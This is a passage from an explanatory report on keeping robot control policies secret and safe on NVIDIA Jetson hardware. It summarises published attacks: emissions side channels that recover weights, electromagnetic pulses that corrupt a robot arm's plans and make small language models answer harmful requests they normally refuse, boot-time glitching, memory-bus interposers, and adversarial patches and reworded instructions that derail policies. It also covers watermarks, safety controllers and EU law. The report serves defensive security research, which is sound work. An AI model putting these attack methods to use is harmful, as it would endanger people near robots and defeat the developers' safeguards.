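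On Thor, the data wouldn't have to cross a link, and copying 3 MiB at full memory speed takes only about 0.01 milliseconds. But the GPU would still have to stop after each multiplication, signal the processor and wait for the secure world to finish. Nobody appears to have measured how long this takes on a Jetson.

The enclave's arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than the transfers. With precomputed noise, Saini and colleagues' version took 3.61 seconds to process a 128-token prompt before LLaMA-3 8B produced its first word. With fresh noise, the same step took 187 seconds. The example policy has three-eighths as many weights but six times as many tokens, which suggests about 8 seconds per control step with precomputed noise. Saini and colleagues' code used a single processor core. Even if the work were split perfectly across all 14 of Thor's cores, it would take about 0.6 seconds and leave no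 processor time for the robot's other programs.

Designs that exchange data with the enclave less often are faster, but they expose more. TransLinkGuard masks the activations only once per layer, so 18 layers would add about 5 milliseconds of transfers. But the GPU handles several of each layer's intermediate results unmasked, including those that feed attention, and these can reveal what the cameras saw. LoRO's average overhead would raise 40 milliseconds to 60, and Collapse has already broken LoRO's disguise. In *SLIM*, a design from 2026, Wang, Guan and colleagues write that frequent exchanges with the enclave slow the schemes that have security guarantees, while the efficient schemes are insecure.

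TEESlice has the best chance of meeting a robot's deadline, because training can keep the secret part small. A developer could attach private slices at only a few points in a public model, which would limit the trips and the arithmetic. Only an experiment on a real policy would show whether so few slices can hold everything the robot has learned.

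## Whether the attacker has the robot in hand

The protections described so far are mainly meant to stop software attacks. But robots are sold, leased, repaired and sometimes stolen, so the person trying to copy a policy may have the robot in hand. The four views differ mainly in how much weight they give this attacker. Securing the whole device or enclosing the GPU can work well if attackers are nearly always remote. Against someone holding the robot, both depend on how well the chip resists tampering, and the more likely such an attacker is, the stronger the case for assuming that someone will read the model.

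Most GPU enclaves are not designed to stop an attacker who has the device in hand. StrongBox excludes physical attacks, ASGARD covers only software attacks, and NVIDIA's data-centre protection is meant to withstand simple probes but not sophisticated tampering. Wang and Oswald point out that TrustZone has no formal threat model, and that researchers usually assume an attacker who controls the ordinary operating system. Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but harder to justify for a robot whose owner may be the attacker.

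### Measuring the chip from outside

A GPU's electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes, so someone with a probe near the chip can learn about the weights without reading memory or running any software. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on two Jetson boards.

The attack works because a GPU adds up a layer's products a few at a time. If the running sum is 4 and the next input is 3, a weight of 0.5 would bring the sum to 5.5 and a weight of 2 would bring it to 10. The chip stores these two results as different patterns of ones and zeros, which produce slightly different emissions. One measurement is far too noisy to distinguish them, but over millions of measurements with different known inputs, the correct guess at the weight matches the emissions better than the other guesses.

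The main target was EfficientNet-B0, a small image-recognition network, which the researchers filled with random weights:

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Weights and offsets recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |

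The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) gives about 15 million measurements for the Jetson Nano, but the table uses BarraCUDA's own upper limit of 20 million.

Horvath and colleagues also recovered weights on the Orin Nano from a dense layer, a linear step (y = Wx + b) that accounts for much of a policy's arithmetic. The attack took about 300,000 measurements per weight and required the attacker to choose the layer's inputs. Deeper layers with 8-bit weights are harder to attack because the GPU combines four products in one instruction. The attacker has to consider about 4.3 billion combinations of four weights instead of 256 values for one. The researchers suggested ways around this but didn't show them working in deeper layers.

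The equipment included a fast oscilloscope, a probe and a fan to replace the heat sink. The attacker also had to know the network's architecture and have an identical board to practise on. The attack didn't depend on a software flaw, and NVIDIA's closed TensorRT software didn't prevent it. Memory encryption wouldn't help, because the GPU has to compute with decrypted numbers. The researchers list shielding, added noise and shuffling the order of the multiplications as possible defences, but they didn't test them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended preventing physical access, which a company that sells robots to the public can hardly do.

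Nobody recovered a whole model in these experiments. Horvath and colleagues say that doing so would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or state could afford it. The claim is plausible for a small network. After aligning the measurements, they needed about six minutes per 16-bit weight. If that means six minutes on one graphics card, a network with 5 million weights would take 57 years on one card, or three weeks on 1,000 cards. Renting the cards would cost $100,000 at an assumed price of 20 cents per card-hour.

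The example policy has 3 billion weights, so the same calculation gives $60 million. Collecting 20 million measurements at four control steps per second would take 58 days. Better methods could reduce these figures a lot. For example, the policy uses the same weights for 768 tokens in each step, so one measurement contains many chances to observe each weight. In 2026, researchers published two newer attacks of the same kind as BarraCUDA. Kraken uses electromagnetic signals both near the device and farther away, and LLMscope probes chips optically.

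### Disturbing the robot while it works

Someone who has the robot can also change what the policy computes. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used brief electromagnetic pulses to corrupt data travelling between a Jetson's processor chip and its memory. The attack doesn't copy weights or activations, so it matters more for safety than for theft.

Their robot was a small arm with six joints and two cameras. It used SmolVLA, an open-source policy running on a Jetson Orin Nano, to pick up a red cube and put it in a box. Each run of the policy planned 50 actions. The researchers compared the plan after each pulse with the plan the policy would have produced without the pulse.

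When the researchers aimed pulses at the stage that processes the images and the instruction, 3.8% of the pulses produced what they call silent faults, in which the plan changed by at least 10 degrees at some joint but the movement still looked ordinary. Another 0.3% produced erratic plans, a few of which differed from the correct plan by 119 to 359 degrees. The arm carried these out in less than a second and recovered within about two seconds, because the next plan came from intact data. Twice, the arm moved as if to pinch one of the researchers.

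A pulse during startup can do lasting damage, because the software loads the weights once and keeps using them. Of 163 such pulses, 17% corrupted some weights. About a third of the corrupted policies produced erratic plans, so roughly one pulse in 18 made the robot dangerous until someone shut it down or reloaded the policy.

The robot's standard software ends the task when the policy outputs an invalid number, which would have halted the robot after many of the faults that struck while it was running. The researchers changed the software to discard the faulty plan and continue with the previous one. In the image-and-instruction stage, about four pulses produced invalid numbers for every one that changed the movement, so with the standard software an attacker would usually stop the robot several times before succeeding. A simple check in the motor controller could also catch the erratic plans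 that followed start-up faults, because they contained jumps of more than 10 degrees between consecutive steps, but it would miss silent faults.

Wang and Oswald describe AI models on GPUs as resilient to random faults. But on a Jetson, memory encryption spreads a small fault over a whole 16-byte block, and the resulting random values may be enormous. In one case, eight weights, all smaller than 0.05, became values such as −24,768. Without encryption, the same pulse might change fewer bytes, and Horvath and colleagues don't know whether that would make the attack easier or harder. NVIDIA's documentation leaves open whether the memory encryption detects changed data. In the experiments, the Jetsons kept computing with the corrupted data, so the encryption did not detect the changes.

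The language-model experiments tested something else: whether a pulse could make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Both models had about a billion weights, and the requests came from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one unsafe answer when the researchers made up to 50 attempts at each:

| Model | Jetson Orin Nano | Jetson AGX Thor |
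|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53% | 40% |

A single pulse while Thor loaded the weights had a lasting effect. In the most successful cases, the number of refused requests fell from 98 to between 23 and 35 for Llama, and from 93 to 47 for Gemma, with little or no loss of general ability.

These results don't mean that 34% or 97% of attacks on a robot would succeed. SmolVLA is not trained to refuse instructions, and the researchers didn't run the robot experiments on Thor. They chose which weights to target in the language models by studying public copies. An attacker targeting a proprietary policy would have to find sensitive weights by trial and error, which the researchers didn't test. Causing the erratic movements took less precision, though, because many different weights could produce them.

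Most of the work used laboratory equipment, but a set-up costing under $1,000 also caused faults on the Orin Nano. The researchers had to remove the heat sink and cool the chip separately. They describe an attack in which a maintenance visitor briefly holds a small device next to the robot, but they didn't demonstrate it under those conditions.

Secure boot and disk encryption don't help here, since the attack leaves the signed software and the stored model unchanged. An enclave that only blocks unauthorised reads wouldn't help either, because a pulse changes memory without going through the memory controller. Memory with integrity protection would probably detect the damaged block, but the robot would still have to stop safely. Horvath and colleagues recommend shielding, pulse sensors and checking fingerprints of the weights in memory, but they tested none of these. They also warn that a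 concentrated pulse could damage more bits than ordinary error-correcting memory can handle.

### Faults while the computer starts

A fault is more useful to a thief while the chip is still checking its software. If the fault makes the chip skip the right check, the chip starts the attacker's software, and the rest of secure boot no longer protects the model.

Researchers broke into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance computer, by disturbing its supply voltage. The abstract of their 2023 talk at a CCC hacker conference, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, reports that they gained root access and could extract code, user data and a key unique to the computer. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later described a similar attack on the next generation of the hardware, and found no new defences against it.

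In a test on one chip, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts per second, so a success took about six seconds on average and the whole test took half an hour. The controller was a hobbyist's microcontroller board. The attack also required removing parts from Tesla's board. The researchers don't say how long they spent developing it.

The fault made the computer's security processor accept a substitute for the certificate that Tesla's signature checks depend on. The later checks still ran, but the attackers' software passed them.

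Tesla had protected the weights in a way that resembles a GPU enclave. The computer downloads them encrypted, a separate processor handles the key, and the decrypted weights stay in secure memory used by the neural-network accelerator. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the key to the weights among the secrets an attacker can extract, because the separate processor holds it in its own memory. The chip's root keys, which stay inside the encryption hardware, appeared to be safe. The researchers warn that the attack threatens Tesla's weights. They demonstrated control of the computer and a route to the model, but their slides don't show any decrypted weights.

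A Jetson could have a similar weakness if its maker puts the key to a model file in the encrypted key blob, which OP-TEE decrypts in the secure world. A boot fault that gave an attacker control of the secure world would expose the key. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on Orin or Thor.

The evidence is stronger for an older NVIDIA chip, the Tegra X2, which Tesla used in earlier versions of Autopilot. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze started with a single headset, used fault injection to copy the chip's BootROM, and found a flaw in its USB recovery mode. The flaw affects every Tegra X2 and NVIDIA can't patch it, so the difficult work on one device produced an attack on all of them.

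### Probes on the memory lines

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack on the encrypted memory that enclaves in current Intel and AMD servers use. They placed a small circuit, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic.

SecurityWeek reported that the interposer can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000 and that attackers have to solder it to the module. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system kernel, a level of access that an enclave is supposed to withstand.

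As on a Jetson, equal values at the same address look the same once encrypted. According to Intel (2025), the researchers used this to build a dictionary linking encrypted values to plain ones, for data with few possible values. They recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. The attack also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which rely on the processor's enclave to establish trust. The researchers ran GPU work outside the enclave and still passed NVIDIA's check.

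Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. Intel says its enclaves aren't meant to stop any of these attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company doesn't plan a fix.

Tapping a robot's memory would be harder than tapping a server's. Server memory plugs into a slot, while the memory on a Jetson module is soldered down, in two packages on the Orin Nano and eight on Thor. An attacker would have to remove a package and fit an adapter beneath it that works at full speed. The chip also spreads data over several memory channels, so one adapter would capture only part of the traffic. Some phone chips have their memory stacked on top of the processor, which leaves no memory wires on the board to tap. Nobody appears to have published the cost of an adapter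 for either design. Much of the extra expense would probably go on skilled labour and ruined boards, which might deter a hobbyist but not a company that wanted the policy.

On today's Jetsons, the attacker would gain little from all this. An attacker who controls the kernel can already read the weights, and one who doesn't would see encrypted blocks of eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible values to list in a dictionary. The danger is greater for a future robot chip with an enclave. An attacker who recovered its attestation key could send the developer's server a false report and receive the key to the model without tapping the weights. A designer could reduce this risk by keeping all work with attestation keys inside the processor chip.

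### Whether a higher cost is enough

People often defend imperfect hardware by arguing that it only has to make theft cost more than the thief can gain. This argument works when each theft has to be worth its own cost, as it does for someone who spies on one home at a time.

A stolen policy is different because one copy can run on a whole fleet. If developing an attack costs $500,000 and the robot and equipment cost another $10,000, the first copy costs $510,000. A manufacturer that puts the copy in 10,000 robots spends $51 per robot on the attack. Giving each original robot its own encryption key doesn't change this, because the weights are identical once decrypted.

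Updates make an old copy of the policy less valuable, but a thief who wants the new version doesn't have to start over. If the weakness is in the chip, most of the $500,000 pays for developing an attack that also works on that version. Kühnapfel and colleagues reused most of their Tesla attack on a new generation of hardware, and anyone can exploit a BootROM flaw like Katze's for as long as robots contain the chip.

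The thief may still struggle to use the copy widely. A policy trained for one arrangement of cameras and joints may need retraining for another robot, and a company that sells robots with a stolen policy risks a lawsuit. Developers have the most to worry about if their competitors build very similar robots, or if their customers could run extra machines without paying for licences.

Whether cost is a sufficient defence therefore depends on the method. For a large policy, recovering every weight from emissions could cost more than training a competing model, at least with BarraCUDA's method. Once someone has developed a boot fault that takes seconds to repeat, using it costs much less. A saboteur doesn't have to make a profit, and someone who wants to injure a person may need only one robot.

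### An experiment that could settle it

No one in these experiments tried to copy a policy with billions of weights running on a current robot chip that was locked down as in a finished product. A robot maker or a public institute could run that test with a few dozen Thor modules. It would burn the security fuses, close the debug ports, encrypt the disks and remove administrator access. It would also train a policy just for the test, so that a successful theft would do no harm.

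Several independent teams would each receive some modules and perhaps $100,000 and six months. One would try faults during start-up, another would tap the memory lines, and a third would measure emissions. A team would succeed if its copy worked on another robot and completed about as many tasks as the original. For the emissions team, recovering one full layer would be enough to estimate the cost of recovering the rest. The organisers would record the cost of the first copy and the cost of repeating the theft on a fresh module with an updated policy.

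If the team attacking the startup checks could repeat its attack cheaply, securing the whole device would not protect a valuable policy from someone holding the robot. An enclave that relied on the same checks would probably fail too. If every team failed, a developer would have a much better reason to trust the hardware, although one failed attempt is weaker evidence than one successful theft. Thor has no GPU enclave, so testing the second view would require running the same test on the first robot chip that has one.

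## Fourth view: assume the policy will be read, and what follows for proprietary and safety-critical models

Until someone sells a robot chip with a tested GPU enclave, a developer can plan as if the policy will leak and try to limit the harm. The best argument for this is that a small risk per robot adds up across a fleet. Suppose each robot has a one in 10,000 chance per year of meeting someone who copies its policy. If 10,000 robots have the same weights and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Over three years it is about 95%.

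No developer discussed here has publicly adopted this view as its answer to the missing enclave. Some already take steps consistent with it, such as running the policy on a server, but they cite computing power as the reason.

Securing the device is still worthwhile, but a developer who takes this view also has to ask what harm would follow if that security failed. Depending on the owner, the harm could be the copying of the model itself or an injury that the copy makes easier to cause.

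### Keeping the valuable model on a server

Developers can keep most of the weights off the robot by splitting the policy in two. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on an earlier Google DeepMind model, describes a large "backbone" in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot that turns the backbone's output into actions. The developers split the model because a large one may not run on board. They reduced the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, and the whole path from observation to action takes about 250 milliseconds.

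Physical Intelligence, an American developer of robot policies, has run whole policies off the robot. It published timings for a model with 3 billion parameters, the same size as the example policy. A request from a mobile robot took 139 milliseconds, including 97 for the model and 21 for the network. For a stationary robot, the network took 6.9 milliseconds. Modal (2026), a cloud company that hosts some of this work, puts the network delay at 10 to 15 milliseconds when the servers are near the robots. This is a vendor's figure, but it is consistent with the other two network timings.

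Robots can hide much of this delay by planning several actions at once. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends running slow policies on a separate server. The robot keeps carrying out its current list of actions while the server computes the next list, then blends the two where they overlap.

Irregular delays and lost connections are harder to handle. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that the cloud's answer is based on the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed by the time the robot acts. A robot that uses 50 positions per second finishes a 50-position plan in one second. If no new plan has arrived by then, it needs a small policy of its own or a controller that can bring it to a safe stop.

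The thief still gets whatever runs on the robot and whatever the server sends to it, which in a split model includes the backbone's activations. The robot's kernel can record them along with the images and commands, and the thief can train an imitation on the recordings. The server can refuse requests that come faster than a working robot would send them, but a patient thief can record the robot doing its normal work.

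The server could be at the customer's site and use a data-centre GPU that supports confidential computing. The customer would then have physical access to it, but a few servers are easier to lock up and inspect than hundreds of robots.

### Keys that expire, and contracts

If the policy has to run on the robot, the developer can encrypt the model file and issue a key that works for, say, one day. The robot requests a new key each morning, and the developer stops issuing them if someone reports the robot stolen or the customer stops paying. The exchange takes little time, but a robot that can't reach the server when its key expires can't load its policy. A longer-lasting key makes this failure less likely, but it also gives a thief more time before the key expires.

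Expiry protects a robot that someone steals while it is switched off, but not decrypted weights that someone copied while the policy was running.

A contract can make a customer liable for copying the model, but it doesn't stop the copying. The developer can forbid customers to extract the model or train an imitation on its outputs, and can reserve the right to inspect suspect robots. Contracts work best against established companies that have something to lose in court. They don't bind a burglar or a remote intruder, and the developer still has to show where a suspect policy came from.

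### Marking each copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own policy. If each customer's copy carries a different mark, the developer can also tell whose copy leaked.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, put the mark in the random numbers from which some policies start each plan. The policy normally draws a list z and turns it into movements. For some plans, the marked version uses

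z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βr

where a secret key generates the list r, and β sets the strength of the mark. With β = 0.6, a random value of 1 and a key value of −0.5 give 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The mixture has the same bell-shaped distribution as ordinary random numbers, so someone without the key can't recognise it from individual draws.

To check a suspect robot, the developer records its motor commands and searches for the starting numbers that would make the developer's own model produce them. The developer then compares those numbers with the lists that different keys generate. Liu and colleagues tested two policies on two sets of simulated tasks. With 16 runs, they picked the right key out of 33 for all four combinations of policy and task set. With a single run of π0.5, they picked it only 44% of the time on one set of tasks and 23% on the other. The mark raised or lowered task success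 by at most a few percentage points.

Marking every robot separately requires a stricter test than marking every customer. In one of the four combinations, the researchers set a threshold that a wrong key passed once in 1,000 checks. Comparing one suspect with 10,000 keys at that threshold would produce about 10 false matches on average. A threshold that lets through one wrong key in a million would reduce this to 0.01. The researchers' statistical model suggests that the right key would still pass, but they didn't measure errors that rare.

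The main weakness of this mark is that it sits in the routine that draws the random numbers, not in the weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief can reach neither. A privileged attacker on a robot can copy the weights and run them with ordinary random numbers, which removes the mark. Training an imitation on the policy's outputs also removes it, and in tests detection fell to chance. The mark is therefore best at catching a customer who resells access to a policy running on a protected server. Even there, in one combination, heavy smoothing or added jitter in the commands could hide the mark while the robot still did its job.

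Some older methods instead mark the weights by training the policy to make a telltale movement when it sees a secret trigger. A stolen copy keeps this mark. But the developer has to train a separate trigger for each customer, and Liu and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can weaken the mark.

A thief also won't let the developer inspect the robot. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* proposes a mark that the developer can detect on video. The mark shapes the small random variations in the robot's movements so that they fall in a secret frequency band. Liu and colleagues tested a simple narrow-band mark of their own and found that a filter could remove most of it. Detection from a single run fell from 82% to 17% for one policy and from 95% to 18% for the other. The video method adds its mark by replacing the policy's random numbers, so someone with the weights could also leave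 the mark out.

### Releasing the weights openly

A developer can also publish the weights, which leaves nothing to steal. OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two of the policies in the experiments below, are openly available. According to Liu and colleagues, research policies are often open, while commercial versions are usually private adaptations trained further on the company's own data and customers' tasks.

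Publishing the model doesn't slow it down, but competitors get it too, and the developer can't withdraw it later. The developer has to earn its money from the robots, the support or the private adaptation. A company that publishes its base model and ships the adaptation on robots still exposes the adaptation. It loses more if that last stage of training would be hard to repeat.

### What the weights add to an attack on safety

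A safety assessment has to distinguish secrecy from integrity. Secrecy means that nobody reads the weights without permission, and integrity means that nobody changes the weights, the software or the commands without the robot detecting it. A thief who copies a policy breaks its secrecy but leaves the robot working as before, while an attacker can break its integrity by corrupting the weights without ever reading them.

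Theft can still lead to harm, because someone with the weights can search for inputs that make the robot misbehave. The best-studied example is an adversarial patch, a picture designed to mislead a policy when it appears in the camera's view. Suppose one motor command is 0.5 times the brightness of one pixel plus 2 times the brightness of another. An attacker who knows the weights can see that the second pixel has four times the effect. An attacker without them has to change the pixels and watch what the robot does, which takes many attempts because real patches have thousands of pixels.

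Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared the two kinds of attacker. One had the weights. The other could send images and instructions to the policy and see only the actions it returned. The researchers used an image generator to keep the patches looking natural, and also tested an older method. The table shows how often the policy failed its task in the LIBERO simulator:

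| Policy and attack | No patch | Ordinary picture | Patch made with the weights | Patch made from actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, older method | 23.5% | 39.5% | 99.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenVLA, new method | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 86.0% |
| π0-FAST, older method | 14.5% | 20.8% | 58.0% | 31.3% |
| π0-FAST, new method | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |

When OpenVLA's weights were hidden, a patch made with the older method did little more harm than an ordinary picture. Against patches made with the new method, hiding the weights protected OpenVLA much less and π0-FAST not at all. How well secrecy protected the policies therefore depended on the attacker's search method.

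The search without weights is slower. By default it makes 204,800 requests to the policy, which would take just over 14 hours at four control steps per second. With the weights, the new method needed only minutes on a single data-centre GPU to reach a high failure rate. A server's operator can notice hundreds of thousands of odd requests, but a robot's owner can run them at home unnoticed. An enclave that hides the weights but accepts any image from Linux wouldn't prevent the search without weights.

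These are rates of failed tasks, not injuries, and a task counts as failed if the robot freezes. Han and colleagues also printed a patch and showed it to a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. In other trials a patch made the arm move forward when it shouldn't have.

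A third attacker has neither the weights nor access to the policy and has to design the patch on a different model. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, made a patch that the policy mistakes for its own arm, so that it plans movements from the wrong starting point. They designed it on one version of OpenVLA and tried it on other policies:

| Policy attacked | Failures without the patch | Failures with the patch |
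|---|---|---|
| The version used to design it | 16% | 100% |
| Three other versions of OpenVLA | 17% to 45% | 99.6% to 100% |
| Four versions of UniVLA | 2% to 7% | 25% to 100% |
| Four versions of CronusVLA | 4% to 14% | 12% to 28% |

The patch worked almost perfectly on closely related models and much less well on CronusVLA, which has a different design. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also found weak transfer between dissimilar policies, with a patch designed on OpenVLA reducing π0's success rate only from 92% to 86%.

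Secrecy therefore helps a developer most when its policy differs from every public model and strangers can't freely query its robots. Many companies get less protection because they build their policies from a public model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that adversarial patches designed on a base model still worked on its fine-tuned versions, though usually less well than patches designed with full access to those versions.

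*SABER* (2026) attacked several policies by rewording their instructions, without using images or the policies' weights. The attacks reduced task success by 20.6% on average and increased violations of the tasks' physical constraints by 33%.

### Why safety shouldn't depend on secrecy

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should be secret, because users can replace it. A policy has nothing like a key, so if a stolen copy reveals an adversarial patch that works, the developer has to retrain the policy and update every robot, and the new version may share the weakness.

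Secrecy also hinders people who might help. Someone testing a hospital's robot could find a dangerous patch in minutes with the weights but might run out of time without them. If a policy passes a test done without the weights, it may have passed only because the search was weak.

But finding a patch doesn't mean anyone can fix the flaw it exploits. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues classed about a third of the attack papers as work on adversarial inputs and found no defence paper that addressed such inputs. Han and colleagues report that their patches still worked when the image was altered in common ways before reaching the policy. If outsiders publish flaws faster than developers can repair them, openness may help attackers more than it helps patients.

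A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the weights to a few independent testers under a confidentiality agreement. Keeping the weights from everyone else may then delay attackers. But the developer should judge whether the robot is safe assuming an attacker already has the weights, because it probably won't know when one gets them.

### Protections that work even if the attacker has the weights

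The developer can sign the model file, and the robot can refuse to load weights that fail the signature check. Reading the file does not weaken this protection, because making a new valid signature requires the developer's private key.

The check has to run somewhere the kernel can't alter it, such as the secure world, or a privileged attacker will skip it. It also has to cover the weights after they reach memory, since a fault or an intruder can change them later. The robot can't check all 6 GB at every control step, but at 1 MB per step it would check the whole policy in 6,000 steps, or 25 minutes. That would catch lasting damage, though perhaps not before the robot had acted on it. These checks wouldn't detect a patch, because a patch changes only what the camera sees.

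Something outside the policy therefore has to limit what the robot can do. A safety controller is a small, separate computer between the policy's computer and the motors. It has its own sensors for position, speed and force, and the robot's Linux system can't change its program. If the policy commands one metre per second near a person and the limit is 0.25, the controller slows or stops the arm. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at a quarter of the speed it hits with a sixteenth of the energy.

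The controller applies the same limits whether a dangerous command comes from a patch, a stolen password, an electromagnetic pulse or an ordinary mistake by the policy. It can't detect that a slow, gentle movement is delivering the wrong medicine. Stopping isn't always safe, since a humanoid may fall over and an arm may be holding something heavy above a person. The designer has to choose a safe response for each situation.

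Permissions can cover some of what force and speed limits miss. For example, when a robot fetches medicines from a locked cabinet, its policy can send a request to open a drawer, but the hospital's pharmacy system opens it only if there is a matching prescription. A reworded instruction or a patch might cause the policy to request the wrong drawer, but that drawer would stay shut. This works for actions that another system can recognise and block, such as opening a door or entering a ward. It is much harder to apply to the way a robot grips a patient's arm.

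### What European law asks for

Two European Union laws address many of these issues, and both emphasize integrity more than keeping a model secret. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers to identify safety-critical software and data, protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption, and have the machine record changes to its software. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

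The regulation also says that machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act outside their defined task and movement space, and that people must be able to correct them at any time. It is debatable whether this covers a policy whose weights stay fixed after training, but a separate controller would help a maker meet these requirements either way.

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software that connect to a network or another device. Its main duties apply from December 2027, but under its text the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts in September 2026. Makers must protect data confidentiality according to the product's risks, control access and provide security updates. They must also protect programs, commands and settings against changes that the user hasn't authorised.

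That last rule is meant to protect the user. A developer that wants to hide its weights from the robot's owner has a commercial interest that the act isn't meant to protect, and neither law requires a GPU enclave. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because the EU's medical-device rules have their own requirements for software and IT security. Those rules would cover a surgical robot but probably not a robot that only carries laundry around a hospital.

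### A warehouse-robot maker and a hospital

A maker might have 40 packing robots in a customer's warehouse and worry mainly that a competitor will copy the policy. The robots stay in one building with a good network, and they may already depend on that network. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes packing robots from the company Ultra that run its π0.6 model in customers' warehouses, with people stepping in when the model gets stuck. One robot worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy.

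This maker should first ask whether the policy is worth stealing. If it is a public model with a few days of extra training, the maker can run it on the robots, secure them and rely on the contract. If it took years of private data, the maker should keep it on a server in a locked room at the warehouse and leave only a small fallback policy on each robot. The server should get the key to the weights only after it passes attestation. A mark in the random numbers is also useful in this setup, because the customer can't easily reach the routine that draws them.

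The hardware could be expensive. If one run takes 97 milliseconds and each robot needs a new plan every 250 milliseconds, a GPU can serve two robots, so 40 robots need 20 GPUs. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, that is $15,000 per robot, less whatever the maker saves on the robots' own computers. Processing several robots' images together should reduce the number of GPUs needed. The customer could still train a model to imitate the policy, but it would learn mostly about packing in that one warehouse.

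A hospital that buys a robot to fetch medicines loses little if someone copies the policy, but a lot if the robot hurts a patient, sends images of patients elsewhere or stops working when the network fails. It should prefer a policy that runs on the robot, with signed weights, a separate safety controller and a pharmacy system that controls which drawers open. It should also ask the maker to turn off any logging of activations, because they can reveal what the cameras recorded.

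Before the robot enters a ward, an independent tester should get the weights and try to make the robot fail, including with printed patches. Some patches will probably work. The robot passes if it still stays within its speed and force limits, keeps the wrong drawers shut and calls a member of staff when it freezes. If the maker refuses to hand over the weights because its warehouse robots use the same policy, it could offer the hospital a smaller policy that it is willing to disclose.
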